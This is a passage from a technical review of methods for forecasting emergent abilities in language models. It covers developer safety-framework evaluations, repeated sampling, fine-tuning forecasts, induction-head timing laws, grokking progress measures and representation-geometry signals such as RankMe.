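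The events that meet this standard also differ from the ones a forecaster cares about. The standard does not require a sudden change, so an ability that grows slowly over the whole training run could count as emergent. Nor is a sudden gain enough to meet it. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of an internal program that works only once its last component is in place. Performance then jumps, but they do not regard the jump itself as emergence. If the program finds flaws in software, the model's developers need a warning even if the jump does not count as emergence.

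Krakauer and colleagues do not claim to offer a way to forecast. They say that no theory yet predicts which tasks models will master simply by growing and which require a reorganisation inside the network. Their approach could still help forecasters indirectly. If researchers found a few internal variables that govern an ability, those would be obvious candidates to track in the next training run.

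### What AI developers monitor

The companies that train the largest models can save as many checkpoints as they like and have a strong interest in knowing which capabilities will emerge. But the early warnings in their public safety frameworks are mostly tests of behaviour.

Google DeepMind used the term "early warning evaluations" in the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024. These test a model's abilities, with an alert threshold low enough that the company should notice a dangerous ability approaching before the next round of tests. The company aimed to repeat them after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The tests can give warning if the ability grows gradually, because a partial version shows up first, but not if it goes from absent to present between two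 rounds.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of dangerous capability, including biology and chemistry. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI wants "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests of a model's outputs, so that it can test more often. Its models now improve more frequently, sometimes without a major new training run. More frequent testing may detect a new ability sooner, but it does not forecast one.

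In August 2026, OpenAI announced preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, at which OpenAI's framework requires safeguards even during development. This was a warning about a model that already existed. The same announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes work to strengthen monitoring "across all stages of the training process". It was partly a response to a security incident, so this monitoring is probably meant to catch harmful actions, not to predict new abilities. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, from eWeek, reports that the company is preparing another version of the framework, so its practice may change.

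Anthropic has also defined its thresholds by what a model can do, such as whether it can fully automate entry-level AI research. The most direct test is to give the model that work and see how it performs. An early version of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy called for tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after three months. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* pointed out that it was unclear whether the three-month rule applied during training. Anthropic has since revised the policy several times and released version 3.0 in February 2026.

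A jump can begin and end within a fourfold increase in compute. During a single run, compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of training tokens, so a team that tested a model at 2 billion tokens would test it again at 8 billion. In the models of Olsson and colleagues, induction heads formed between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, so both tests would have missed the change as it happened. The companies may well record internal signals that they do not publish, so the frameworks show only what they have promised to test.

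### The case for looking back

Forecasting an ability often requires retrospective work first. Howe's alarm depends on the previous-token head, and researchers had learned this head's role in induction by studying trained models. Without that work, he would have had little reason to choose it over thousands of other internal quantities. He names the lack of such knowledge as one of the main obstacles to using his method on frontier models. Most of the abilities that worry developers have no known precursor, and his method can test a proposed precursor but cannot find one.

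Explanation is also a legitimate aim in itself. Olsson and colleagues tested whether induction heads cause models to get better at using earlier text. Removing a head from a finished model shows only that that model needs it, so they instead changed the architecture to give each token information about the one before it, which a previous-token head normally provides. One-layer models then gained an ability to use earlier text that they otherwise never develop, and in deeper models the improvement came sooner. This is strong evidence about the cause, and its value doesn't depend on whether anyone uses it to predict when a jump will happen.

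Researchers run into problems when they treat a lead time measured in hindsight as the warning time to expect in the next run. Barez and colleagues argue that early-warning signals need prospective validation before anyone can consider them reliable. Researchers who publish retrospective studies can make that validation much easier by including the signal's exact formula, its threshold and the criterion for the event, so that another team can apply all three unchanged to an unfinished run.

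## Forecasts from outputs, smaller models and training settings

To use an internal signal, a team has to work out which part of the network matters for an ability and then measure that part at many checkpoints. This is worthwhile only if the signal gives better forecasts than information the team already has or can easily get, such as the model's answers, results from smaller models, the training settings and the loss curve. Several groups have built forecasts from this information alone. Most of their methods predict how large or how well trained a model must be before an ability appears. One predicts when the ability will appear within a training run, and another predicts whether a network will generalise at all.

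### Success rates that ordinary tests round to zero

A model that solves a problem once in 50,000 attempts will almost certainly fail a test that allows only one. A larger model that succeeds once in 500 attempts will usually fail too, although it succeeds a hundred times as often. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) look for this hidden progress by giving small models many attempts.

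The PassUntil method samples answers to a question at random and checks each one until r of them are correct. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. In the experiments, r was 1 or 2, and sampling stopped after about 100,000 attempts if it had not already succeeded. For example, if the second correct answer comes on attempt 40,000, the estimate is 2/40,000, or 0.005 percent. Unlike a smoother substitute such as edit distance, this rate estimates how often the model gets the whole answer right, which is what the forecaster cares about.

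To extrapolate to larger models, they assume that the loss on each token of the correct answer falls towards zero as a power of the number of parameters N. Multiplying the token probabilities then gives a success rate of about

P(N) = exp(−c · N^(−α))

where c and α are positive constants. Taking the logarithm twice turns this curve into a straight line:

log(−log P) = log c − α · log N

Suppose a model with 100 million parameters succeeds in 0.001 percent of attempts and one with a billion parameters in 0.1 percent. The line through these two points predicts 1.6 percent at 10 billion parameters and 8.3 percent at 100 billion.

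Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and used those up to 1.5 billion to predict the performance of the largest. For HumanEval, a set of programming problems, they fitted a separate curve to each problem, using the loss on the correct answer to help where small models almost never succeeded. They predicted a success rate of 5.987 percent, and the actual rate was 5.990, making this the most accurate of their four predictions. The relative error was about 3 percent on HumanEval for models trained on a different mix of data, 2 percent on questions about dates, and 19 percent on naming a film from a row of emoji.

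These are good predictions over a small increase in scale. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and used about 2.6 times the compute. It still failed 94 percent of the programming problems and over 99 percent of the other questions, so the experiment did not reach the steep part of the curve.

Some abilities do not follow the straight line. On five of eight tasks in which the model had to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples, success rates grew faster and faster relative to the line, which Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence. They could fit a curve to this growth afterwards but did not forecast it. The other three tasks lacked one or two data points because the smallest models failed all 100,000 attempts.

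Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several circuits, or groups of components, that can each solve the task. If the best circuit determines the result and each one improves along its own straight line, small models depend on a circuit that starts well but improves slowly. In larger models, a faster-improving circuit overtakes it. Small models' answers then reflect only the slow circuit, but a measurement inside the network might detect the faster one earlier. The evidence for this explanation is weak. A formula with two circuits fitted the curves better than a straight line, but it also has more adjustable constants, and Hu and colleagues describe their own check as superficial. They do rule out the alternative that the growth speeds up because a task requires several reasoning steps. If each step follows the straight line, the hardest one slows the growth down.

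### Fine-tuning small models to predict larger ones

Repeated sampling does not work on multiple-choice tests, because a model that knows nothing still guesses some answers correctly, which hides small improvements. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, developed a method that can use such tests even if every available model performs at chance. They found that fine-tuning on examples of a task makes the ability appear in weaker models (those with a higher pre-training loss), and that more examples make it appear in weaker models still.

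Snell and colleagues worked with OpenLLaMA, an open series of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their forecast starts from six to nine checkpoints of the smallest model. These checkpoints scored at or near chance in the few-shot setting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and the weights stay unchanged. The researchers fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on different amounts of task data, down to a few hundred examples in many cases, and tested every copy.

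They then describe performance as flat until the pre-training loss L falls to an elbow E, and as rising in a straight line from there:

performance = A · max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

Here B is the score before the ability appears, A is the slope after it appears, and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. The position of the elbow depends on D:

E(D) = k · (log D)^q + C

A program fits A, B, k, q and C to all the results together. It gives more weight to small amounts of data, because these are closest to the case of no fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues then extrapolate to that case. Zero has no logarithm, so they set D to the number of examples in the prompt, e.g. five for MMLU. The resulting E is the loss at which a model should begin to beat chance without fine-tuning.

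They checked the forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, which do gain the abilities, and counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the true elbow. To find out how early the method works, they refitted the formula without the latest checkpoints. The reach in the table is the training compute of the first model with the ability, divided by that of the best model used in the earliest successful forecast.

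| Benchmark | Error with all small checkpoints (nats) | Reach (times the compute) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.041 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.022 | 3.9 |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 0.064 | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.003 | 1.9 |

CommonsenseQA has the smallest error and the shortest reach. When Snell and colleagues left out only the last checkpoint, the error rose from 0.003 to nearly 1 nat. Even the 5th percentile of the method's error range was 0.86 nats, so its uncertainty estimate would not have warned a forecaster who did not know the answer that the forecast was badly wrong. The reach on GSM8K depends on which result one counts. The forecast missed by 0.11 nats without the last three checkpoints but by only 0.04 without the last four, and the figure of 3.9 comes from leaving out four. Snell and colleagues attribute the failure with three left out to noise.

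The true elbow was already known for all four benchmarks. Snell and colleagues make only one forecast of an unknown outcome, for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which the three sizes of LLaMA 2 they tested scored at most 0.16 percent. They predict that a LLaMA 2 model would begin to solve these problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. Checking this would require a much larger model trained on the same data.

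The APPS forecast shows roughly how large an error of 0.1 nats is. The predicted elbow is only about 0.15 nats below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model, but a model would need 4.6 times as many parameters to reach it. On that part of the curve, a forecast that is off by 0.1 nats would be off by a factor of two to three in model size. The conversion is different for the smaller OpenLLaMA models, but the 0.1-nat criterion for success may be rather generous for forecasts that extend to models with two to four times the compute.

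Snell and colleagues do not know why fine-tuning moves the elbow. It might speed up a change inside the model or bring out an ability that is already there. They also point out that their forecasts extrapolate much less far than the thousandfold that OpenAI reported for abilities that smaller models already show.

### How reliable predictions across scale are

Like Du and colleagues, Snell and colleagues use pre-training loss as a measure of scale. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed in 2025 that this measure also works across architectures, training settings and tokenizers if the training data are the same.

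Losses are not comparable between models trained on different data, so the researcher has to measure all models on a shared text. Snell and colleagues did this for two OpenLLaMA series with different training data and correctly predicted which series would beat chance on MMLU first. But the choice of shared text can change the result. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama. On a question-answering task, RedPajama seemed better when they measured the loss on C4, and C4 seemed better when they measured it on program code.

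Lourie and colleagues also re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling, and found a smooth, predictable relationship between loss and performance on only 18 (39 percent). On the others, performance got worse with scale, went up and down, was very noisy, showed no trend or improved suddenly. Sudden improvements are particularly hard to forecast because a curve fitted to models below the jump may not hold for models above it.

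A regular scaling curve in one study may not recur in another. Performance on CommonsenseQA scaled smoothly in one project but irregularly in a second, which used fewer answer options and differed in other ways. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, showed no trend in one project because the models tested covered too narrow a range of losses.

The 39 percent is the share of tasks with regular curves in a single earlier study, so it does not measure how often forecasts succeed in general. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites the same figure without adding a second measurement. Lourie and colleagues think better techniques may eventually make such predictions more reliable. For now, they advise checking that a task scales predictably in one's own setup before relying on a forecast. Another approach, which Berti and colleagues attribute to Zhang and colleagues (2024), uses proxy tasks, which are simpler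 tests whose results in small models correlate with the later ability.

### Predicting when induction heads form from the training settings

A forecaster can predict the timing of one well-studied jump before the run even starts. Aoyama and colleagues date the formation of induction heads by the first knot of a piecewise linear fit to the prefix-matching score. They assume that the number of updates U, or training steps, up to this point depends on two settings, the batch size B (passages per update) and the context length C (tokens per passage):

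U = e^a · B^b · C^g

In logarithms, this becomes a linear equation:

log U = a + b · log B + g · log C

Ordinary linear regression can therefore estimate the constants. From 35 models with between 50 million and 6.9 billion parameters, Aoyama and colleagues obtained a = 13.26, b = −0.37 and g = −0.62, so that

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

When they included model size as a third factor, its estimated effect was practically zero.

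For a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024, the natural logarithm of U is 13.26 − 0.37 × 2.77 − 0.62 × 6.93 ≈ 7.94, which gives about 2,800 updates. Each update covers 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 tokens, so the heads should form after about 46 million tokens. In three runs with these settings, the heads formed after an average of about 3,200 updates, so the prediction was about 13 percent too early.

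Multiplying U by B · C gives the law in terms of tokens, e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38. So doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by 23 percent but increases the number of tokens by 55 percent.

The correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens overstates the law's accuracy, because both numbers contain the factor B · C, which ranges from about 500 to 2 million across the models. Even a rule that predicted the same number of updates for every model would therefore show a substantial correlation. In a stricter test, Aoyama and colleagues repeatedly fitted the equation to four fifths of the models and predicted the updates for the rest. The law explained between 77 and 93 percent of the variation in the models left out, which is a strong result for an equation with two inputs.

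The law predicts the same date for runs with identical settings, so it would give one date for all of Howe's 30 transformers, which differed only in their seed. In the experiments of Aoyama and colleagues, the standard deviation between seeds ranged from about 2 to 16 percent, depending on the settings. An internal signal that predicts differences between seeds adds information that the law lacks. A signal that has been compared only across runs with different settings may only reflect those settings.

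The law also cannot predict whether the heads will form at all. For a batch size of 16 and a context length of 16, it predicts that they will form after about 9.4 million tokens, but this is one of the runs in which they never formed.

Aoyama and colleagues address this question separately with two properties of the training text. Frequency, f, is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same passage. Reliability, r, is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. They trained 60 models on artificial text with different combinations of the two and found that heads form above a boundary of roughly

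r = 0.156 · f^(−0.378)

If a tenth of the tokens are repeats, for example, about 37 percent of the repeats must have the same continuation. A developer can measure both proportions before training. However, Aoyama and colleagues fitted the boundary to small models with a context length of 64 and did not test the formula on other models.

The timing law has other gaps. It does not include the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move in each update and was the same in all the models Aoyama and colleagues trained themselves. At the largest context lengths, the heads seemed to form later rather than earlier. The researchers suspect, but did not establish, that long passages make it harder to find the right earlier token. Above all, fitting a similar law for another ability would require data from many runs in which that ability had already appeared.

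### Early oscillations of the loss and grokking

Finding out which settings lead to grokking takes a lot of compute, because every attempt needs a long run. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to identify runs likely to grok from the training loss over the first few hundred steps. They trained small transformers on addition modulo 97 with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. In one successful run, the network had memorised its training equations within 300 steps and generalised at about step 7,000.

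The loss of networks that later generalised tended to oscillate. To measure this, Notsawo and colleagues filter out the slow downward trend and split the remaining signal into waves of different frequencies with a Fourier transform. The spectral energy is the total strength of these waves:

energy = ∫ |F(ω)|² dω

where F(ω) is the strength of the wave with frequency ω. A smooth loss curve has an energy near zero, and a strongly oscillating one has a high energy. They calculated the energy over the first 400 steps and compared it with the validation accuracy at step 10,000. Plotted over the grid of learning rates and weight decays, the two quantities formed similar patterns.

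A reliable rule of this kind would be useful, since in the run described above it would have given a warning about 6,600 steps before the network generalised. But the main evidence is a visual similarity between two plots. Notsawo and colleagues do not set a threshold for the energy there or count how often one would have predicted correctly. They also note that high learning rates can increase the oscillations without leading to grokking. They add that a negative relationship between energy and generalisation could be as informative as a positive one, so a forecaster would have to choose in advance whether high or low energy predicts generalisation.

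A simpler explanation for the similarity is that the learning rate and weight decay affect both the early oscillations and the final accuracy. The experimenter knows both settings before training, and a rule based on them might predict grokking just as well. Runs with the same settings but different seeds would show whether the oscillations contain any further information.

Notsawo and colleagues also used the training settings to forecast when a network would generalise, so that they could decide when to stop a run. The step at which the network generalises follows a curve of the form a · s^(−γ) + b, where s is the share of all equations in the training set, so networks with more training data generalise sooner. They fitted this curve to successful runs and stopped other runs that had not generalised 1,000 steps after the predicted point. A stopped network might still have generalised later,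 so its run can't be labelled negative with certainty.

The methods make different kinds of prediction, so the distances in the last column of the table are not directly comparable.

| Method | What it needs | What it predicts | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Several smaller models, answers a program can check, a chance score near zero | Success rate of a larger model | 1.6 times the parameters, about 2.6 times the compute |
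| Fine-tuning small models | Checkpoints that perform at or near chance, task data for fine-tuning | Pre-training loss at which the ability appears | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute |
| Fitting task scores to the loss | Models whose scores already follow a regular curve | Score of a larger model | Varies by task; 18 of 46 tasks had regular curves |
| Batch and context law | Batch size and context length | Update at which induction heads form | Before training starts |
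| Repetition in the training text | Frequency and reliability of repeated tokens | Whether induction heads form | Before training starts |
| Early loss oscillations | Training loss over the first 400 steps | Whether the network generalises by step 10,000 | About 6,600 steps in one run, with no count of hits or false alarms |

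## Warning signals from circuits whose role is known

When researchers know which components of a network produce an ability, they can measure how far those components have formed before the ability appears. To build such a progress measure, they usually reverse-engineer the trained network to find the computation that produces the ability. They then define a number for how much of this computation is present and calculate it at every earlier checkpoint.

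Researchers can define the number in several ways. They can delete everything except the mechanism and measure how well the network still performs, or delete only the mechanism and measure how much worse the network gets. They can also compare a component with an ideal version of itself, e.g. by measuring how much attention a head gives to the token that a perfect induction head would attend to.

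### How a small transformer adds on a circle

The most thorough example concerns grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. Training used 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums, and each step covered the whole training set, so one step was one epoch. The network soon got all its training sums right, but its accuracy on the others stayed low until about epoch 10,000, when it climbed to nearly 100 percent.

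The finished network treats numbers as positions on a circle, like the hours on a clock. The number a becomes the angle wₖ · a, where wₖ = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the frequency, i.e. how many times the angle goes round the circle as a goes from 0 to 113. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and the remainder takes care of itself because a full turn leads back to the start. The network works with sines and cosines of the angles, which it combines using two identities from school trigonometry:

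cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb)

For each possible answer c, it then produces a logit, the raw score that determines the probability of that answer:

logit(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ · cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

The sum runs over five key frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, with weights αₖ. For example, 100 + 20 = 120, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 113. For c = 7, a + b − c is 113, a whole number of turns at every frequency, so all five cosines equal 1 and, with equal weights, add up to 5. For c = 8, they are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which add up to about −2. A single frequency would separate the answers poorly, because some wrong answer always lies just 1/113 of a turn from the right one and has a cosine of 0.998. That wrong answer differs from one frequency to another, so summing over several frequencies separates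 the right answer more clearly.

Nanda and colleagues tested this description by deleting parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70 percent. Ten directions in the layer of neurons just before the output carry the sines and cosines. Removing them raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

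### Restricted and excluded loss

The same deletions provide the progress measures. To compute the restricted loss, the researcher takes the logits for all pairs of numbers at a checkpoint, splits them into waves with a Fourier transform, and recalculates the loss using only a constant and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. The restricted loss falls as the trigonometric mechanism becomes able to do the task alone.

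To compute the excluded loss, the researcher deletes only the key frequencies and measures the loss on the training examples. A network that has only memorised these examples hardly depends on the five key frequencies, so its excluded loss is low. The excluded loss rises when the network begins to use the trigonometric mechanism even for sums it had memorised.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
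|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

For about 8,000 epochs, both measures changed while the training and test losses stayed flat. The general mechanism was already forming, but the memorised solution was still in place. Weight decay favours the general mechanism because that mechanism solves the task with smaller weights. Test accuracy jumped only during cleanup, when weight decay removed the memorised solution.

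An alarm at the first rise of the excluded loss would have come after 15 percent of the wait for generalisation. But Nanda and colleagues drew the boundaries between the phases after seeing the complete curves, and they did not set a threshold for an alarm. They write that they lack a "general notion of criticality" that would let them predict the timing. The measures change fairly smoothly during circuit formation, so no particular value shows that generalisation is about to begin.

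### Why the measure needed a finished network

Nobody could have calculated the restricted loss during the first run, because it depends on five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues read off the finished network. A network trained from a new seed may end up using a different set, because 113 is prime and any frequency from 1 to 56 therefore works as well as any other. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies out of 56, and a researcher who tried them all on an early checkpoint would probably find some that looked promising by chance.

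Nanda and colleagues also tracked the Gini coefficient of the network's weights, which measures how unevenly they are spread over all frequencies. Computing it doesn't require knowing the finished network's key frequencies. It rose sharply only during cleanup, when the test loss was already dropping, so in this experiment it was a nowcast.

A rule for new runs could track all 56 frequencies and raise an alarm when a few become stronger than the rest. It would need its own threshold and would work only for this kind of task. Nanda and colleagues stress that their analysis took a lot of manual effort and that larger models use more circuits to solve much harder problems.

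### The two heads behind induction

Researchers can use the way attention works to measure induction heads in a new network without first reverse-engineering it. Each token has a query and a key, two lists of numbers calculated from its hidden state, and a head gives most weight to tokens whose keys match the current token's query. In the sequence A B C A B, an induction head at the second B has to find C from the fact that C came after a B, because C's own identity doesn't help.

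The previous-token head has already copied the identity of the first B into the hidden state of C. The induction head computes C's key from this copied information, so the key matches the query of the second B. An ordinary one-layer transformer cannot do this, because the copying has to happen in an earlier layer than the matching.

Olsson and colleagues score the two heads separately. The previous-token score is the average attention that tokens in ordinary text give to the token directly before them. For the prefix-matching score, they repeat a sequence of random tokens and measure the attention that each token gives to whatever followed its earlier occurrence. Aoyama and colleagues write this as a formula for a sequence of n tokens shown twice:

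score = (1/n) · Σ attention from token i to token i − (n − 1), for i = n + 1 to 2n

In the sequence A B C A B C, n is 3 and the second B is token 5, so the formula gives token 3, which is C. A perfect induction head scores 1. With n = 50, a head that spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far scores about 0.014. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3 percent of the 1,024 heads in Meta's Llama-3-8B score at least 0.3, and that some reach 0.98.

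That paper treats a high prefix-matching score as enough to identify an induction head. This test may not be strict enough for large models. Olsson and colleagues found a small number of heads in models with more than 16 layers that passed the prefix-matching test but had negative copying scores, so those heads did not meet the full definition.

A team can fix the formula for the prefix-matching score before a run begins, which makes the score more useful for forecasting than the restricted loss. However, it measures the finished induction head, which forms at about the same time as the ability. In an example from Aoyama and colleagues, the score and the average rank of the correct token among the model's predictions changed abruptly at the same time. Only the share of correct predictions rose a little later, partly because it ignores any improvement in rank that doesn't bring the correct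 token to first place.

The previous-token head is a better candidate for an early signal because the induction head depends on it, and Howe used it for his alarm. It is also easier to describe than the induction head. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the attention patterns of both kinds of head in two-layer models with idealised versions. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, he reports that perfect previous-token attention recovered 99 percent of the loss difference caused by removing the head. For the induction head, a simple matching rule recovered about 65 percent, and a rule that also matched pairs of tokens recovered another 10 percentage points.

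### Changing when the circuit can form

Induction heads and in-context learning may appear together because they have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues raise the possibility that the model learns at this point to combine its layers in general, which would make induction heads possible along with other mechanisms. To test causation more directly, they changed the architecture, which gave one-layer models the ability to learn in context and made it appear sooner in deeper ones.

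In this "smeared key" architecture, the key of each token is a mixture of its own key and the one before it:

new kⱼ = σ(α) · kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) · kⱼ₋₁

Each head has its own trainable α, which σ converts into a number between 0 and 1. If σ(α) is 0.3, the key comes 30 percent from the token itself and 70 percent from its predecessor. This mixing makes a previous-token head unnecessary.

The researchers saved checkpoints of the small models in this experiment every 50 steps, or about every 50 million tokens, so they could see the jump move. They consider the experiment only weak evidence about large models, where other mechanisms may contribute and the mechanism may change later in training.

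The experiment also shows that an alarm based on a previous-token head might miss the event, because a smeared-key model can gain the ability without one. This could happen in ordinary models too. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of induction heads that work differently. An earlier head attends to the previous copy of the current token and passes on that copy's position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. A precursor with a known causal role in one architecture may therefore be absent from another, so a team should check which mechanism its type of model uses before relying on the alarm.

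### Grammar and factual recall

A simple rule gives the correct answer in arithmetic and in repeated random tokens, but grammar is less regular. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studies BERT, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads specialise in a grammatical relation, such as the one between an adjective and its noun.

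To measure this, the researchers find the best head for each relation and check how often its strongest attention links a word to the word it depends on. The unlabeled attachment score is the share of links that are correct, tested on 1,000 newspaper documents. They measure the ability itself with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable English. The model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher score, so guessing would give 50 percent.

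They date each change by the sharpest upward bend in its curve f:

break = the t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

For the ten-checkpoint example used earlier to compare jump detectors, with Δ = 1,000 steps, this gives step 6,000, which is also the first knot of the piecewise fit. Like that fit, it can date a change only after it has happened.

In runs with three different seeds, the attachment score rose abruptly, and the BLiMP score followed. Both rose during a steep drop in the training loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, so the attachment score can't have risen much more than 10,000 steps before the BLiMP score. The loss began to drop at about the same time as the attachment score rose, so someone watching only the loss would have known just as early that something was changing, but not that the change involved grammar.

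Chen and colleagues then tested whether the structure matters by adding a term to the training loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. The table shows the averages after 100,000 steps.

| Syntactic attention | Loss (lower is better) | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
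| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

When the structure was suppressed throughout training, neither abrupt change clearly appeared. This is evidence that grammatical ability depends on the structure, but Chen and colleagues' claim that the structure is necessary is rather strong. The model still scored 0.67 on BLiMP, well above guessing, and they acknowledge that it eventually finds other ways to represent some of the grammar. The suppression penalty also made the model worse at filling in words generally, which may explain some of the lower BLiMP score.

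The suppressed runs are negative runs of a sort, since the jump didn't take place, but they can't provide a realistic false-alarm rate because the penalty suppressed the signal that would have raised the alarm. In a more useful negative run, the attachment score would rise by itself and grammatical ability would not follow.

A rise in the attachment score may indicate that grammatical ability is coming, but a larger rise does not reliably mean a better model. Rewarding syntactic attention left the BLiMP score unchanged and made the loss much worse. Among ordinary runs with different seeds, measures of syntactic attention did not correlate with the models' abilities.

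*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) studies factual recall. The plateau in factual recall that Barez and colleagues describe resembles grokking more than the BERT case, because the internal change happens while the score is flat. To forecast from such a circuit, a team would also need to know how far it has to develop before the plateau ends.

### Choosing a threshold

An alarm based on any of these measures needs a threshold, which is hard to set when a mechanism has several parts. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) held selected activations fixed throughout training to find out what induction heads need to form. They identified three subcircuits whose interaction produces the abrupt change.

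An interaction of this kind can make gradual growth look sudden. Suppose a mechanism's strength is the product of the strengths of its three parts. When each part is at 30 percent, the whole is at about 3 percent. When each is at 50 percent, the whole is at 12.5 percent, and when each is at 90 percent, it is at 73 percent. A threshold on the whole mechanism would give late warning. A threshold on one part would give earlier warning, but it could raise a false alarm if another part never develops. Tracking all three parts and basing the alarm on the weakest would be safest.

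Adding up the contributions of many heads can have a similar effect. Suppose 20 heads each add to the logit of the correct token, and each head's contribution grows gradually from 0 to 0.5 over 1,000 steps. Suppose also that the token starts with odds of about 1 to 400 (a logit 6 below all the alternatives combined).

| Step | Contribution of each head | Total | Probability of the correct token |
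|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.1 | 2 | 2% |
| 400 | 0.2 | 4 | 12% |
| 600 | 0.3 | 6 | 50% |
| 800 | 0.4 | 8 | 88% |

No head changes abruptly, yet the model goes from almost always wrong to mostly right within 600 steps. An alarm triggered when the strongest head reaches 0.45 would go off at step 900, too late to be useful, while one triggered when the total reaches 2 would go off at step 200.

The highest prefix-matching score of any single head is a reasonable signal in a two-layer model where one head accounts for most of the ability. In a large model, the total across heads may be better, but it includes heads unrelated to the ability. If all 1,024 heads of Llama-3-8B spread their attention evenly over a test sequence with n = 50, their scores would add up to about 14. The 30 or so heads that score at least 0.3 may contribute as little as 9. A team that uses the total should therefore subtract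 the score expected from even attention, then set a threshold based on earlier runs of the same kind of model.

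## Warning signals from the geometry of representations and of the loss

For most abilities, nobody knows which attention heads or other components are responsible. A forecaster can still measure general properties of the network, such as how many dimensions its hidden states occupy or how steeply the loss rises around its current weights. These geometric measures require no reverse-engineering, so a team can compute them from the first step of a new run. But hidden states and the loss change for many reasons during training, and a geometric change may be unrelated to the ability the team cares about, or to any new ability.

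### RankMe and the collapse of hidden states

RankMe estimates how many dimensions a set of hidden states uses. Suppose a model turns each of 200 test questions into a hidden state of 128 numbers. Together they form a table with 200 rows, and a singular value decomposition breaks this table down into perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that gives its strength. Dividing every singular value by their sum gives shares sᵢ that add up to one. RankMe is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

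RankMe = exp(−Σ sᵢ · log sᵢ)

If the shares are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, the entropy is log 2 and RankMe is 2, because the hidden states use two directions equally. With shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, RankMe is about 2.6, because all four directions are in use but one dominates.

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) tested whether RankMe changes before a model gains an ability. Billa trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters. Each model trained on eight tasks at once, including copying, sorting and multiplication, each at three levels of difficulty. Billa counted an ability as acquired at the first of three consecutive checkpoints with an accuracy of at least 50 percent. The models acquired 142 of the 144 combinations of task, level and size.

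In every model, RankMe dropped sharply on all eight tasks during the first 200 to 1,000 steps and later recovered. The table shows when the smallest and largest models acquired six of the tasks at the middle level.

| Task | Step, 405,000 parameters | Step, 151 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two-digit numbers | 400 | 100 |
| Copying five tokens | 700 | 400 |
| Sorting five numbers | 1,100 | 500 |
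| Two-digit addition | 5,700 | 2,600 |
| Modular arithmetic | 6,500 | 3,500 |
| One-digit by two-digit multiplication | 6,900 | 3,400 |

Billa classes addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication as hard. In every case on these tasks, RankMe reached its lowest point before the model acquired the ability, often by thousands of steps. Models learned the easy tasks while RankMe was still collapsing or soon after, which left little or no time for a warning.

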